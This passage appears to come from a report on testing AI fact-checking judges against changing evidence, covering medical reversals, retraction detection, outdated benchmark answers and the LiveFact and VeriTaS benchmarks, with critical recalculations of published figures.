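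Even a reversal on these lists may not refute the original claim. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include breast screening for women in their forties. They cite a trial of 160,921 women in which the group offered yearly mammograms had 0.83 times the breast cancer mortality of the other group (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.04). That interval includes both no effect and a reduction of a third. A judge that had marked the original claim as "refuted" would have been overconfident even before 2024, when the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40.

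### What retraction counts measure

Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions, the papers journals withdraw from the scientific record, had more than 68,000 in its database in November 2026. The library of Hamburg University of Technology, TUHH (2026), reports a record of more than 10,000 retractions in 2023. But in testimony to the US Congress, Retraction Watch traced the spike around that year to 11,000 papers that the publisher Wiley retracted after buying another publisher, Hindawi.

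Differences between publishers are just as large. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports rates from about 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. These rates depend on how many bad papers a publisher accepted and on how hard it later looked for them. The blog post *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the current overall rate at around 0.2% and argues that 40% to over 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. That estimate is open to dispute, but the lack of a retraction is clearly weak evidence that a paper's findings are right.

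A retraction does not show that a finding is false. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or faked peer review, and other studies may support the same claim. The judge should remove the retracted paper and reassess the claim using the remaining evidence.

### Testing models on changed conclusions

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the questions at least once, and the label had changed for 512 of these (a third). That share is far above the 4% that Bashir and colleagues found, partly because the test covers several versions of a review over up to two decades. Two annotators checked the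 labels of all 512 changed questions.

Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information". Based on the label totals, 237 questions went from "not enough information" to a firm answer, 160 went the other way, and only 115 reversed between "supported" and "refuted".

Eight models then answered the questions without looking anything up. The table gives each model's F1 score, averaged over the three labels. For each label, F1 combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of that label's cases it found. Random guessing would score about 33.

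| Model | All 16,501 questions | 512 changed questions, latest answers | 512 changed questions, old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 33.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 33.2 | 29.3 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 35.3 | 36.3 |

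Vladika and colleagues don't report a separate score for unchanged questions, but 12,122 of the 16,501 items come from reviews that nobody had updated, so the first column mostly reflects questions with no recorded change. Every model scored 3 to 13 points lower on the changed questions, close to random guessing.

The scores suggest that the models mostly did not know the answer in either version, although the team concludes that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. A model that had memorised the old answers would score much higher on them than on the latest ones. Six models scored higher on the old answers, but by less than five points, and the other two scored higher on the latest answers. The models gave the outdated label 32% to 41% of the time, and random guessing would give it 33% of the time. A habit of answering cautiously could also produce part of the difference. "Not enough information"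 was the old label for 46% of the questions and is the latest label for 31%, so a model that always gave that answer would score higher on the old answers even if it remembered none of the reviews.

### Probiotics for premature babies

In necrotising enterocolitis, part of a premature baby's bowel dies. Cochrane reviewers have asked several times whether probiotics (live bacteria given with feeds) prevent it. In 2008 they supported using probiotics for babies over 1,000 grams and called for a large trial in smaller ones. By 2014 they had more trials and wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". In 2020 a new team considered only very premature or very small babies, rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and asked for more large, high-quality trials. The 2023 update kept that conclusion.

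Vladika and colleagues label the 2014 version "supported" and the 2023 version "not enough information". Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review, and Vladika and colleagues present this answer as a case of outdated knowledge. Citing a superseded review was certainly a mistake, but the estimated benefit had only shrunk from a reduction of more than half in 2014 to one of nearly half in 2023. The reviewers had mainly become less confident in the trials and were now asking about a narrower group of babies.

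The reference answer is itself doubtful. The labelling instructions for GPT-4o mini ruled out choosing "not enough information" merely because certainty was low, so "supported" is a defensible label for 2023 too. A useful verdict would be "probiotics may reduce the risk, with low certainty, especially for the smallest babies", but none of the three labels can express that.

### Why older conclusions have an advantage

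Language models tend to remember what appears often in their training text, and older conclusions have had more time to spread through news stories, textbooks, websites and later papers. Vladika and colleagues could check this for OLMo 2 because its training text is public. They counted how often each Cochrane review's title appeared in it, and the counts fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

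The models' scores show a similar decline. Averaged over five models, scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' cutoffs were all in 2023, so they can't explain a drop that began six years earlier. The drop could also reflect harder questions in newer reviews, which the test does not rule out.

A model's knowledge can also decline well before its cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. If medical findings follow the same pattern, a model will have only weak knowledge of corrections published in the last year or two before its cutoff.

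Pęzik and colleagues also describe a case involving a superseded safety standard. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model applied higher, less protective US limits and omitted the limit of 15 that the EU had adopted in February 2024. Its training text ended before that date, so it had no information about the change, but its answer could have included which country's standard it was using and how old its information was. This is a single anecdote about a changed criterion, so it can't show how often models apply old guidelines.

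### Testing models on retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the papers had drawn unusual attention on social media, and all were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' stated cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). For 125 of the papers, none of the models recognised the retraction.

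On a comparison set from eight journals, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers. But because retractions are also rare, most flags would still be wrong. At the current rate of about 0.2%, 100,000 papers would include 200 retracted ones. Models with these error rates would correctly flag about 30 of them and wrongly flag 57 other papers. They would probably do even worse on less famous papers.

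The text of a retracted paper usually doesn't mention the retraction, because journals publish the notice as a separate document and copies downloaded earlier aren't updated. When the models Thelwall tested answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often gave as a reason that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Three retracted papers were accidentally included in the comparison set, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases. They can recognize a retraction when the paper is labeled, but they seldom connect an unlabeled paper with a retraction they may have read about elsewhere.

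The models can't make up for this by finding the flaws themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the comparison papers, Gemma 3 reported clear errors in about 97% or more of each journal's articles.

An earlier study by Thelwall and four colleagues (2025) came closer to what a judge does. They took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT 4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the responses were positive. Some of these responses may have been right, since a retracted paper can contain true claims.

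### Newer models and unexpected results

Models released in 2026 are much stronger, but they can do well on new findings without having learned of them. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. It still correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of findings, excluding null ones (where a study detects no effect).

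Most new results are evidently close to what a model trained on the literature would predict. A medical reversal is usually a null result for a treatment that doctors expected to work, so the 83% figure excludes the kind of finding that should most often change a judge's verdict.

Li and colleagues then removed the findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted and built 25 harder tasks from the rest. Eight models passed 24% to 51% of these tasks without data, and 56% to 95% with public data and tools to analyse it. The tasks tested only whether models could reproduce new findings, so the results don't measure whether models can revise old ones.

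### Living systematic reviews

Systematic reviews go out of date as new studies appear, and AI judges have the same problem. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes an update to a review of animal research on nerve pain, in which a new search three years after the original returned 11,000 publications to screen. Cochrane used to ask for an update every two years, but a fixed schedule wastes effort on topics with few new studies and is too slow for topics with many. One alternative is to check for new evidence first and update only the reviews where it matters. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* reports a check of this kind that gave each of 24 reviews a priority for updating.

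A living systematic review keeps repeating its search, often every month. The reviewers decide in advance what will trigger a new version. They may add every eligible study as soon as they find it, or wait until the new studies could change the conclusion or the confidence in it. If a search finds nothing important, they record the date and leave the conclusion alone. The date lets readers distinguish a conclusion checked last month from one that nobody has checked for years. Monthly searching takes a lot of work, so reviewers usually reserve it for important questions where the evidence is uncertain and more trials are on the way.

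Cochrane gives each new version of a review, living or not, its own identifier and keeps the older versions available. A table of changes lists the date of each update and whether the conclusions changed. A judge can use this record to find what the reviewers had concluded as of a given date and whether they have since changed their minds. But the old abstracts don't include this record. The 2014 abstract on probiotics doesn't mention the 2020 or 2023 versions, so a model that learns from that abstract alone gets no sign that the conclusion is out of date.

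## What happens when a benchmark's answers go out of date?

Cochrane dates its reviews and replaces them when the evidence changes, but most benchmarks are never updated after publication. Two of the most popular are Natural Questions, a 2019 set of questions that people typed into Google, and TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each drew more than 1,000 citations in 2024. When a reference answer is out of date, a model that repeats it scores higher than one that gives the current answer.

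Jiang and colleagues, who reported the China and India example, measured how often this happens in five benchmarks. Besides the two benchmarks already mentioned, they used TriviaQA (trivia questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage) and SelfAware (a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions).

### Finding the outdated answers

The team first picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. They had Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, classify each question three times and took the majority verdict. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, the model found every time-sensitive one and was right 90% of the time overall. Its mistakes were all timeless questions flagged as time-sensitive, which made up about one in six of the flagged questions in that sample.

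On 18 and 19 July 2025, the team looked up the current answers. A program first searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini extracted answers from the results. This answered only 22% of the questions. For the rest, the program split each question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping once Qwen2.5-14B rated the evidence sufficient. Annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found about 90% accurate.

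Each question then had three answers: the benchmark's reference answer, the model's answer and the current fact. A language model judged whether the answers in each pair stated the same fact, and it was right 97% of the time.

### Three measures of an ageing benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has $n$ time-sensitive questions. For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the reference answer, $y_i^*$ the current fact and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

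The **Dataset Drift Score** (DDS) is the share of questions whose reference answer differs from the current fact. It does not depend on the model under test.

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The **Evaluation Misleading Rate** (EMR) is the share of questions on which the model gives the current fact but the benchmark marks it wrong.

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

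The **Temporal Alignment Gap** (TAG) is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the benchmark's reference answers. A positive gap means the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the reference answers.

$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

Here is an invented set of ten time-sensitive questions:

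| Questions | Is the reference answer still current? | The model's answer | Benchmark's mark | Right today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | The current fact | Correct | Yes |
| 5–6 | Yes | Something else | Wrong | No |
| 7–8 | No | The current fact | Wrong | Yes |
| 9 | No | The old reference answer | Correct | No |
| 10 | No | Something else | Wrong | No |

Four of the ten reference answers are outdated, so the drift score is 40%. The benchmark marks the model's correct answers to questions 7 and 8 as wrong, so the misleading rate is 20%. The model is right today on six questions and agrees with the benchmark on five, so the gap is 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points.

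The gap also equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions where the model gets credit for an outdated answer, here 20% − 10%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so the benchmark's total is off by only one question even though three of its ten marks are wrong. A gap of zero can therefore hide many wrong marks. Those marks matter if someone wants to know which answers a judge got right, or uses the marks as a training reward.

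### What the team found

The team tested eight models released between July 2023 and late 2024. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest misleading rates among them.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share of all questions | Published drift score | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
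| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive reference answers were outdated by July 2025, depending on the benchmark. Both ends of that range are probably mistakes, because they match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same two benchmarks to two decimal places, and they conflict with the paper's other results.

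GPT-4o mini's scores on BoolQ show the conflict. The model gave the current answer to 77.8% of the questions, but the benchmark marked that answer wrong on 17.1% of all questions. The other current answers, on 60.7% of the questions, matched the reference answers, so those references weren't outdated and BoolQ's drift score can be at most 39%. The model matched the reference on 73.3% of the questions in total, so it got credit for an outdated answer on 12.7%. Adding the 17.1% and the 12.7% gives a drift score of at least about 30%. The same calculation gives at least 35% for Natural Questions, well above the published 24%.

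With these corrections, roughly 28% to 39% of the time-sensitive answers in four of the benchmarks were out of date, as were at least 35% of those in Natural Questions. The corrections also weaken the paper's suggestion that older benchmarks have drifted further, since TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have nearly the same score despite being five years apart.

In 28 of the 40 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the model's answers agreed more with current facts than with the benchmark's reference answers. All 12 exceptions came from the four Llama models. The other four models were GPT-4o mini, Ministral 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

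This difference can reverse a ranking. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% against the reference answers and Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1%. Qwen2.5-14B led by 63.8% to 57.6% when both were scored against current facts, so a developer who used the benchmark to choose an up-to-date judge would have picked the less accurate one.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that outdated references penalise newer models more. General ability seems to matter more than release date, because a model has to be able to give the current answer before a benchmark can penalise it for doing so. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was among the newest tested, but its misleading rate was lower on all five benchmarks than that of Llama 2 7B, which is more than a year older.

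### Why BoolQ's passages bring back old answers

BoolQ normally pairs each question with a passage for the model to read. The team ran the time-sensitive questions with and without these passages. Adding the passages lowered the gap by 4 to 21 points for seven of the eight models and barely changed it for Llama 2. Ministral 8B's gap fell from +4.9 to −15.8, and GPT-4o mini's from +4.4 to −14.9.

The passages date from when the benchmark's makers collected them, and models tend to favor text in the prompt over what they learned in training. If a passage contains an old fact, a model that would otherwise give the current answer may switch to the old one. On a yes/no question with an outdated reference, each switch counts twice in the gap, because the model loses a current answer and gains an agreement with the reference. A 20-point drop in the gap therefore means the model switched to the old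 answer on about one in ten of the time-sensitive questions.

The models may not have done anything wrong, because BoolQ tests reading comprehension and the answers are supposed to come from the passage. The result matters for a fact-checker because it can retrieve an equally old page, and its users want to know what is true now.

In their reply to peer reviewers, Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The reference answer is yes, but according to current information, viewers can watch free with adverts. The reference answer may have been wrong from the start, because the passage describes a paid version without adverts, which doesn't imply that the ordinary service cost money. The drift score counts every mismatch between the reference answer and the search result, so it can't distinguish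 answers that became outdated from answers that were always wrong.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Search errors can also look like drift. Suppose a quarter of the reference answers are outdated and the search gets one answer in ten wrong. A wrong search result will usually differ from a reference answer that is still right, so another 7.5% of the questions would appear outdated and the drift score would be 32.5% instead of 25%. Other errors could make the score too low. The instructions to Qwen2.5-14B allowed it to accept evidence that was "not the most recent", so an old page could confirm an outdated reference answer. The timeless questions flagged by mistake also lower the score, since their answers can't go out of date.

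The percentages above cover only time-sensitive questions. A reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper multiplied the published drift scores by the time-sensitive shares and found that between 0.8% (TriviaQA) and 8.8% (BoolQ) of each whole benchmark was outdated. With the corrected drift score, BoolQ's figure falls to about 4% or 5%. Outdated answers affect a model's total score even less. The largest effect is on GPT-4o mini's TruthfulQA score, which would rise by about 3 points if the reference answers were current. Its TriviaQA score would rise by 0.2 points.

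The team replied that averaging over the whole benchmark underestimates the bias. Someone comparing two models' general knowledge can mostly ignore outdated answers in TriviaQA, but choosing a judge for current claims depends mainly on the time-sensitive questions, and the benchmarks' answers to about a third of those were wrong.

The choice of models also limits these results. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and none had more than 14 billion weights, except possibly GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Stronger models with later cutoffs probably know more of the current answers, so these benchmarks would penalise them more often.

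### Expired labels in fact-checking

Fact-checking datasets have the same problem. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) built *DEFAME*, a fact-checker that gives a language model tools for searching the web and tracing images. When they examined its errors on MOCHEG, a benchmark of claims up to May 2022, they found that the explanations behind several labels were out of date.

One claim was that a company was developing a lab-grown chicken nugget made from feathers. The label was "not enough information", because the fact-checking site Snopes had written that nobody knew when the nuggets would reach shops. Lab-grown meat has since gone on sale in some countries, but a system that finds this out and gives a firm verdict is marked wrong.

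Even the original label fits the claim badly, because the claim was about development and the explanation was about sale. Other lab-grown meat reaching shops also doesn't settle whether this company was making nuggets from feathers. Anyone updating the label would first have to decide which question it is meant to answer.

Braun and colleagues don't count the expired labels, so the effect on their system's 59% accuracy is unknown. They list three other claims that depend on their date, including "Oreos have a new Lady Gaga-themed cookie", and propose four remedies:

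- **Add dates** to each claim and to the explanation of its label. The old label can then stay, as a verdict for its as-of date. This is the best remedy for most claims, though a system tested this way must also know which date it is answering for.
- **Remove time-sensitive claims.** This is simple, but the benchmark then can't show whether a judge notices change.
- **Update the labels periodically.** Regular refreshing keeps a benchmark current, but scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable.
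- **Check the labels before each evaluation.** Jiang and colleagues' pipeline does roughly this, and the team reported a cost of $49.53 for 798 questions, about six cents each. With one answer in ten wrong, a person would still need to review the labels it proposes to change.

A benchmark is easiest to update when its answers come from a database. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) generates test questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, for each quarter from 2019 to mid-2022. It sorts the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Scoring each group separately shows whether a model has forgotten old facts or hasn't learned new ones, which a single accuracy score can't show.

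Their opening example shows how quickly a reference answer can go out of date. They asked several models for the surname of the British prime minister and counted "Johnson" as correct in an evaluation dated October 2022, although Boris Johnson had left office on 6 September.

### When the documents change

Some benchmarks test only the search step, meaning whether a system finds the documents that help answer a question. These can age even if every answer stays the same, because the documents move or disappear. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) examined one such benchmark in *Still Fresh?*, with 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a software toolkit for building applications on language models. The documents came from ten public code repositories, and the team compared their contents in October 2024 and October 2025.

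LangChain's own repository shrank by 67% over that year. The team took 640 key facts from the 2024 answers and had a language model, Cohere's Command A, check whether any document still supported each one. The 2025 collection supported all but one fact, so 202 of the 203 questions remained fully supported.

The documents that supported the answers were often in different repositories a year later. LangChain's repository held 50.9% of the relevant documents in 2024 and 24.8% in 2025. For a question about an error in loading PDF files, 92% of the relevant documents were originally in LangChain's repository. By 2025 they were spread over six repositories, and a competitor, LlamaIndex, had the largest share.

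The ranking of search systems also changed fairly little. The team compared 14 systems using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For the share of relevant documents among the first 50 results, τ was 0.978, so only one of the 91 pairs changed order. For the share of key facts covered by the first 20 results, τ was 0.692, so about 14 pairs changed order. A developer could still use the old ranking to find a good system, but not to choose between two closely ranked ones.

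These results depend on the team having judged the documents again in 2025. Scoring against the 2024 list of relevant documents would have counted many useful ones as irrelevant and required others that no longer existed.

The study kept the key facts fixed, so it shows that the 2025 documents support the 2024 answers but doesn't show whether those answers still work. If code has moved from LangChain to LlamaIndex, a page in the new location can support the old explanation while the old instructions fail. Kuissi and colleagues warn that other collections may behave differently. In Wikipedia, the answer to a question can change along with the page, and they suggest writing new key facts for each snapshot.

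## How can a judge be tested while a story is still unfolding?

Developers can keep a benchmark current by updating its answers, but on the first day of a news story there are often no answers to find, and the right verdict may be that nobody knows yet.

Early projects worked on a simpler problem, keeping the questions or the answers up to date. In 2022 Jungo Kasai and colleagues started RealTimeQA, which took about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from the news quizzes of outlets such as CNN. The questions concerned that week's news, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. The team found that GPT-3 could often give the new answer when a search returned a useful article, but otherwise tended to give an outdated one. A year later Tu Vu and colleagues built FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, most sorted by how quickly their answers change. They kept the same questions and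 regularly rechecked the answers.

FreshQA measures changes in the world more directly, because the correct answer to the same question can change. But both projects rely on a correct answer already being available, so neither tests whether a judge notices when the evidence hasn't come in yet. LiveFact, a benchmark published in 2026, tests this directly. VeriTaS, published the same year, omits this test so that it can use claims people really made.

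### Evidence cut off at three dates

For *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 news events from November 2025. They searched for articles related to each event and built three sets of evidence. The first contains all the articles published up to three days before the date of the main headline, the second all those up to that date, and the third all those up to three days after it. Each event has about 34 articles, and for copyright reasons the researchers kept only each article's headline, outlet and publication time.

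OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims about these events, divided roughly equally into true, false and hard-to-verify claims. The team reviewed every claim in at least three rounds. A judge receives a claim, one of the evidence sets and a few sentences of background on the people and places involved. It then labels the claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous".

LiveFact scores this one verdict against two reference answers. In what Xu and colleagues call Classification Mode, the reference answer is the claim's final status, whatever the date of the evidence. In Inference Mode, it is the final status if a human expert could reach it from the evidence so far, and "ambiguous" otherwise. In the notation used earlier, Classification Mode measures whether the verdict matches the truth of the claim $c$, and Inference Mode measures whether it matches what the evidence $E(t)$ warrants.

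| Reference answer | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Evidence up to the headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Evidence up to three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |
| Final status | 1,468 | 1,451 | 1,473 |

### One claim at three dates

For example, one claim in the February 2026 release, *livefact 2026 02*, is that a gas leak caused an explosion at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, killing at least one person and injuring several, according to Iranian officials and state media. The release gives only the claim's final status, "real", but the labels for the three dates follow from the rule.

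The first reports are from 31 January. Three days earlier there was no explosion to report, so the evidence could not settle the claim and the label would be "ambiguous". On 31 January, Euronews reported explosions in Iran and an Israeli denial of involvement. That headline supports the claim that there was an explosion, but not that a gas leak caused it. In another headline in the set, an official blames a gas leak for the deadly blast. Once a judge can see that headline, the expected verdict is "real", and the label would still be "real" three days later.

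"Ambiguous" is an odd label for the first date, 28 January. The explosion hadn't happened yet, so a claim that it had would have been false. The label makes sense only if the claim is about 31 January, in which case the judge has to make a forecast. The earliest evidence set therefore mixes changes in the world with changes in the evidence.

In LiveFact, 2,100 claims stop being ambiguous between the first and second dates, but only 109, or 2.5% of the total, do so between the second and third. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a judge can tell that the news has not broken yet. It tests much less how a judge handles a story in which details keep arriving for days.

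### What the models scored

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of seven of the 18 models Xu and colleagues tested. The last two rows show what two imaginary judges would score, based on the label counts.

| Judge | Final status: 3 days before | Headline date | 3 days after | Evidence so far: 3 days before | Headline date | 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
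| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 62.2 | 78.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 68.4 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
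| Perfect reader of the evidence | 49.3 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A higher score for final status can mean that a judge went beyond the evidence. Three days before the headline, a judge that never does so can score at most 49.3%. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 55.8%, so it must have been right about some claims that the evidence could not yet settle. It would look like the best judge at that date if judges were scored on final status alone.

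The evidence-so-far score has the opposite weakness, because a judge that always answers "ambiguous" gets 84.2% at the earliest date, more than any of the 18 models. Xu and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score averaged over the three labels, on which this judge would score about 30. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score at that date, 64.

They also subtract each model's final-status accuracy at the earliest date from its evidence-so-far accuracy, and call models with a large positive difference "Uncertainty Aware". The difference counts the unsettled claims that the model called "ambiguous", minus those where it guessed the eventual answer. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would get the largest possible difference, 50.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest actual difference, 38 points, but it was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived, so it may have been cautious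 about everything. GPT-5.2 is a more convincing case, with accuracy of about 81% at the earliest date and 77% at the latest.

Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. Its 23.7% means it did not answer "ambiguous" on at least 72% of the claims that the evidence left open at that date. A fact-checker built on it would have published confident verdicts about events that had not happened.

None of these models is newer than December 2025, so current models probably score higher.

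### Replacing the names

A model might recognise a story from its training data instead of reading the evidence. To check for this, Xu and colleagues replace the people, organisations and places in the claim, the background and the headlines with invented names, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". They then run the test again and calculate

$$\text{SSA factor} = \Delta \times \text{OTR} \times 100$$

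where $\Delta$ is the fall in the model's score and OTR, the overturn rate, is the share of verdicts that change. A judge that relies only on the evidence should give the same verdicts under either set of names, so its factor should be near zero.

The team tested this by training Qwen3-30B on LiveFact's answers. With evidence up to three days after the headline, the model's final-status accuracy rose from 77.0% to 99.9%, but fell to 84.8% when the names were changed. The SSA factor rose from 0.08 before training to 5.18 after it.

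The method clearly detects heavy contamination, but the factor of 0.08 can't be right, because it relies on a published overturn rate of 1.53%, which is too low. The untrained model's accuracy at the latest date fell by 5.6 points when the names changed, which is possible only if at least 5.6% of its verdicts changed. Across all the dates and both modes, the overturn rate must have averaged at least 8%, so the factor is about 0.4 or more. The contaminated model still stands out, but mild contamination would be harder to tell from none.

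At the earliest date, the untrained model's evidence-so-far accuracy rose from 64.6% to 81.6% with invented names, while its final-status accuracy fell from 55.2% to 46.9%. It apparently answered "ambiguous" more often when it didn't recognise anyone. Familiar names seem to have led it to give firm verdicts without evidence, even though it had probably never read about the events. A change in verdicts after renaming can therefore reflect background knowledge as well as memorised answers.

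The deliberately contaminated model did the reverse. Given real names and the earliest evidence, it scored 84.6% against the final status and only 59.2% against the evidence so far, because it had learned how the stories ended and gave those endings too soon.

### Claims written by a language model

Using a model to write the claims makes it practical to cover new events every month. The November claims cost about $56 to generate, and the team did not have to wait for fact-checkers to cover the events. But a claim is labeled false because o4-mini was asked to write a false one, not because anyone investigated it.

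The instructions allowed a false claim either to contradict the evidence or to add an invented detail that the evidence didn't cover. One event concerned three Chinese astronauts stranded on their space station after debris damaged a return capsule. The "fake" claim cites a leaked bulletin showing that they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. An "ambiguous" claim says that China delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit the evening television news. Headlines about the rescue are unlikely to contradict either claim, but a judge that answers "ambiguous" to both loses a point on the oxygen claim. The lack of coverage does count against that claim, because such a dramatic leak would probably have made headlines. Still, rewarding "fake" whenever support is missing could teach a judge the habit that produced several of the mistaken pandemic verdicts.

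The hard-to-verify claims have a recognisable style. The instructions suggested stating a public figure's private motive as fact, or linking two real events as cause and effect without proof. In the January release, *livefact 2026 01*, one such claim is that Thailand freed 18 Cambodian soldiers specifically to create goodwill before talks in China. Later news may never settle a claim like that. A model could do well on these items by learning to label claims about motives "ambiguous", without reading the evidence.

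The generated text also contains errors about the present. The background to a January 2026 story on Venezuelan oil calls Donald Trump a "former President" and Marco Rubio a senator, when they were president and secretary of state. A false claim from the same month has Keir Starmer promising to take Britain back into the EU single market by 2025, which was already over. In *livefact 2025 11*, the November data that the paper tests, the background for one claim calls Andrew Mountbatten Windsor a son of King Charles III, who is his brother. These few examples from a large collection don't give an error rate. But the first two seem to come from a model with an outdated sense of the date, and LiveFact passes such text to the judge as background.

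### Building a benchmark from published fact-checks

VeriTaS starts from claims that professional fact-checkers have already investigated, instead of inventing falsehoods. In *VERITAS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) describe 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 108 fact-checking organisations, with 1,000 claims for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2026. The team has promised to add more every quarter until at least the end of 2028. Many of the claims come with the image or video they describe.

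A program builds each quarter's claims in seven stages:

1. It collects fact-checks that publishers have tagged with ClaimReview, a standard format that search engines can read. The first run, covering 2016 to 2025, found about 371,000.
2. It keeps only organisations that belong to one of two professional networks with published standards, which removes about 15% of the fact-checks.
3. It downloads the full articles.
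4. It looks for the post, image or video in which the claim first appeared, and drops the fact-check if it can't find any.
5. Language models rewrite the claim as a short statement that makes sense by itself and doesn't give away the verdict.
6. Four language models read the article and convert its verdict, which might be "half true" or "three Pinocchios", into a number. The program averages the four numbers and drops the claim if they differ by more than 1.
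7. Language models rewrite some of the false claims to make them true, so that each quarter has equal numbers of true and false claims.

Each claim gets a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means there is not enough information. The score is the worst of the answers to three questions: whether any picture shows what the claim says it shows, whether the text is true, and whether missing context makes the claim misleading. A true sentence attached to the wrong photograph therefore counts as false.

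To check the sixth stage, the team had people score 204 claims. They agreed with the program on 97.5% of them when the scale was reduced to true, false and not enough information. But these people had read the same fact-checking articles, so the check shows only that the program translates verdicts accurately, not that the verdicts were right.

### Squared error and the knowledge cutoff

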